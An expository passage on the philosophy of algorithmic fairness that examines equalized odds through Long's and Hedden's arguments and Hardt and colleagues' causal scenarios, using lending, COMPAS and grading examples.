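Under equalized odds in the base-rate example, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets a loan if they are in group 0 but not if they are in group 1. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concludes that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly.

Critics of equalized odds accept that mistakes may do more harm in one group than in another. Long suggests that pretrial detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining them. But this justification depends on the harm, not on the base rates, so the right thresholds would equalise error rates only by coincidence. Long accepts that the false positive rate can matter in one indirect way. If detaining many harmless people from one community means that each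 further false positive there does more harm than the last, the threshold should take that into account.

Long also argues that a group's higher error rate does not give its members grounds for complaint. Suppose a teacher grades papers from two sections of a class. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and in both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
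|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students who wrote A papers were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there. Without such a reason, he has no valid complaint about the procedure, and if nobody has a valid complaint, the procedure isn't unfair to the section.

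The grades in this example aren't fully calibrated, because an A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 but only 60% in section 2. This doesn't make Filbert's complaint valid. If As were correct 90% of the time in both sections, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in section 2, and the error rates would be 10% and 49%.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on what stays the same when someone changes groups. If Filbert changes sections, his paper stays the same, and the teacher ignores the section when grading it. The lender in the base-rate example uses the group to calculate the probability of repayment. An applicant with x = 0.5 gets a loan in group 1 but not in group 0, so such an applicant in group 0 has a reason to prefer group 1, even though the probabilities are calibrated and both groups face the same threshold. Long could reply that this reason comes from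 using the group to calculate the probability, not from the error rates.

If we hold fixed that a student deserves an A, but not which paper the student wrote, the student is better off in section 1. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) gives conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, a standard based on individual welfare. Whether someone has reason to envy another group therefore seems to depend on what we hold fixed when we compare the groups.

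Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects. Applied to lending, this principle helps show that the disagreement is about what justifies a loan. If actual repayment does, all repayers should have the same chance of a loan, and so should all defaulters, which is what equalized odds requires. If the probability of repayment does, people with the same probability should have the same chance, which a common threshold achieves. Supporters of equalized odds can say that repayers deserve loans because they will repay, and opponents can reply that lenders don't know who will repay.

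Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximization. This objection applies to the equal-risk argument when the lender sets the threshold based on its own profits. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

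Long's last argument is that requiring equal FPRs can lead to implausible recommendations. If a city gave cash to everyone COMPAS rates as likely to be rearrested, a false positive would benefit the person who receives it, and black defendants would still have the higher FPR. To equalise the rates, the city would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants or a lower one for white defendants. In ProPublica's file, 805 black defendants were rated higher-risk but not rearrested, and reducing the FPR for black defendants to the white level would take the cash from about 380 of them. Long infers that equal FPRs seem attractive in the detention case only because the group with the higher FPR is also the disadvantaged one.

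### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the base rates are equal. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin above 50%. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

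| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |

The predictor ignores the rooms, uses only relevant information and is as accurate as possible. Hedden infers that it is perfectly fair, so equalized odds, which it violates, can't be necessary for fairness. The predictor also violates eight other criteria in his list, including demographic parity and equal PPVs, and satisfies only calibration within groups. He adds that if the predictor is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates don't make it even slightly unfair.

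Enforcing equalized odds here would have the strange effect of doubling the expected number of mistakes in room A, from four to eight, without improving the predictions in room B. Room A's error rates would have to match room B's, and the predictor could match them by ignoring the labels of a random two thirds of the coins in room A and predicting heads for 45% of those.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example involves an unusual kind of prediction. Someone could toss one coin a thousand times and learn its bias from that coin alone. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS relies on data about other people. Their reply has three premises:

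1. People have a claim to be treated as individuals, though stronger reasons can override it.
2. Judging someone by how similar people behaved goes against this claim, so it needs a justification.
3. The justification may require that the harm from mistakes be proportionate across groups, and a criterion such as equalized odds may be what makes it so.

They illustrate the second premise with car insurance. A price based only on a customer's own driving record seems less objectionable than one based on the accidents of other people the same age.

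If the premises are right, Hedden's example doesn't rule out equalized odds as a requirement for predictions like COMPAS's. But this doesn't show that equalized odds is required, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion is. The first two premises are also controversial. Some philosophers deny that judging people by statistics is wrong, and others argue that even predictions from one person's record rely on generalisations.

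Hedden's paper also contains a version without coins, in which we take any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan default or re-offending and assign the people it scores to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This version covers predictions based on other people's data, so it weakens the reply by Viganò and colleagues. However, random assignment would give two large rooms nearly the same mix of people, so a big gap in error rates would be a fluke. Race isn't assigned at random, and it influences the features that an algorithm uses. Hedden accepts that the case is unrealistic but holds that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary for fairness.

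Another reply is that the coin's bias is what matters about a person, not how the coin lands, so the label should depend on the bias. Everyone with a bias above 50% then counts as positive, and the predictor makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds. But nobody could check this revised criterion by counting errors, because a lender's records show who repaid, not each borrower's underlying chance of repaying.

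*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* challenges calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's test. It argues that in ordinary hiring we don't assume a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and that algorithms shouldn't be held to a different standard. If calibration isn't necessary for fairness either, preserving it is no longer a reason to reject adjustments that reduce a gap in false positive rates.

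Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, and he allows that a decision maker may sometimes have good reason to use different risk thresholds for different groups. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He draws an analogy with a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks the city would do better to keep the charge and cut poor drivers' taxes than to exempt them. Likewise, he would prefer to leave a fair predictor alone and address injustice elsewhere, though he admits that this isn't always politically possible. Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) also separates the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice.

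### Making one group's predictions worse

A lender can satisfy equalized odds by worsening its predictions for the group it predicts well, which philosophers call levelling down. In the predictability example, the fair optimum refuses loans to 150 more of every 1,000 people in group 1 who would repay, and changes nothing for group 0. Critics ask how a policy can be fairer if it is worse for some people and better for nobody.

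One answer is that people can complain about how they fare relative to others (a comparative complaint) or regardless of others (a non-comparative complaint). Both kinds appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Levelling down removes the comparative complaint of repayers in group 0, who no longer have a lower chance of a loan than repayers in group 1. But it gives the refused repayers in group 1 a new non-comparative complaint, that the lender deliberately ignored evidence in their favour. Repayers in group 0 also keep their non-comparative complaint, because the lender still often refuses them.

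The incentive argument is a better defence. The prospect of losing money in group 1 may lead the lender to improve its predictions in group 0, in which case levelling down would be temporary. This defence fails if the lender can't improve those predictions. It also doesn't require exactly equal error rates, because a lender allowed a small difference between the groups would still gain from better predictions about group 0.

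Equalized odds doesn't always level down. In the base-rate example, more repayers in group 0 get loans, so the constraint helps some people at the expense of others. Whether that exchange is worthwhile is an ordinary policy question, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that formal criteria are poor tools for such questions. It proves that, for colleges that want both a well-prepared class and a diverse one, several popular criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that is worse on both counts than some other available policy.

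### The objection to coin flips

The most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds often decides by a weighted coin flip, so two applicants from the same group with identical features can get different answers. This conflicts with treating like cases alike, which fairness seems to require.

Defenders can reply that both applicants had the same chance. Lotteries are sometimes the fairest procedure available. In one of Long's examples, 50 men and 100 women are all short enough for a caving trip, but only 120 people can go. The fair solution is to give everyone the same 20% chance of being excluded (Long's paper has 25%, a misprint).

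This lottery is fair because the people on the caving trip have equal claims and there aren't enough places. The lender's coin flips lack these features. Under equalized odds, the lender may flip the same coin for applicants with very different chances of repaying, even when it has enough money to lend to all the good risks. The coin's odds also depend on the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues limit the problem in their credit study by randomising over the range of scores that contains the fewest people, but some applicants' loans still depend on the coin.

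If the lender flips a new coin for each application, rejected applicants can also keep reapplying until they get a loan. Someone with a 50% chance each time has an 87.5% chance of getting one within three attempts. The lender could prevent this by keeping to the first result, or by replacing the coin with an irrelevant fact such as the last digit of an account number, which would make the rule deterministic but just as arbitrary.

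### Two causal explanations for the same data

Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios in which equalized odds has the same effect on the data but seems fair in one and questionable in the other. In both, the groups are the same size and have base rates of 88% and 12%. To keep the formulas short, let A be +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0.

- In scenario I, X₁ is a feature such as the language spoken at home. It reveals the group (X₁ = A) but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. X₂ is a feature such as past financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. It is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, and the best score under equalized odds is X₂.
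- In scenario II, the chance of repaying depends only on X₃, a feature such as wealth, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−2X₃)). The groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is X₃, and the best score under equalized odds is X₃ − A.

In scenario I, the chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^(−2(X₁ + X₂))) by Bayes' rule, the same function of the score as in scenario II. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of X₃ in each group to match that of X₁ + X₂. The joint distribution of label, group and both scores is therefore identical in the two scenarios. If repayers and defaulters are weighted equally, the unconstrained classifier's error rate is 8.0% in both scenarios, and requiring equalized odds raises it to 15.9%.

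The moral difference is clearer with two applicants:

| | Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 73% | 27% |
| Score under equalized odds | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision without a constraint | approve | refuse |
| Decision under equalized odds | refuse | approve |
| Scenario I: financial record (X₂) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scenario II: wealth (X₃) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

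In scenario I, the applicant from group 0 has the better financial record. The unconstrained lender refuses this person because of the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling, and equalized odds prevents this. In scenario II, the applicant from group 1 is wealthier and therefore more likely to repay. Under equalized odds, the lender gives the loan to the other applicant because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

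No test that uses only labels, groups and scores can distinguish these two scenarios. Calibration tests can't either, because the most accurate score is calibrated in both. Examining the features may not help, since if a dataset contains X₁, X₂ and X₃, and X₃ = X₁ + X₂, both causal explanations fit it equally well.

A lender would need to know what causes repayment. If giving applicants money made them more likely to repay, that would support scenario II. If wealth only reflected group membership and past conduct, the money would not change their likelihood of repaying. Knowing the cause would not settle what is fair in scenario II, because the difference in wealth may result from injustice, and people disagree about whether a lender should compensate for it. Hardt and colleagues therefore say that neither meeting nor violating their criterion proves whether a classifier is fair.

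Counterfactual equalized odds, one of the causal versions of the criterion listed in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, replaces the recorded label with the outcome that would follow from a particular decision. The change matters in college admissions, where admission may affect whether a student graduates. It doesn't distinguish between Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, because if the lender's decision has no effect on the label, the causal version is the same as ordinary equalized odds.
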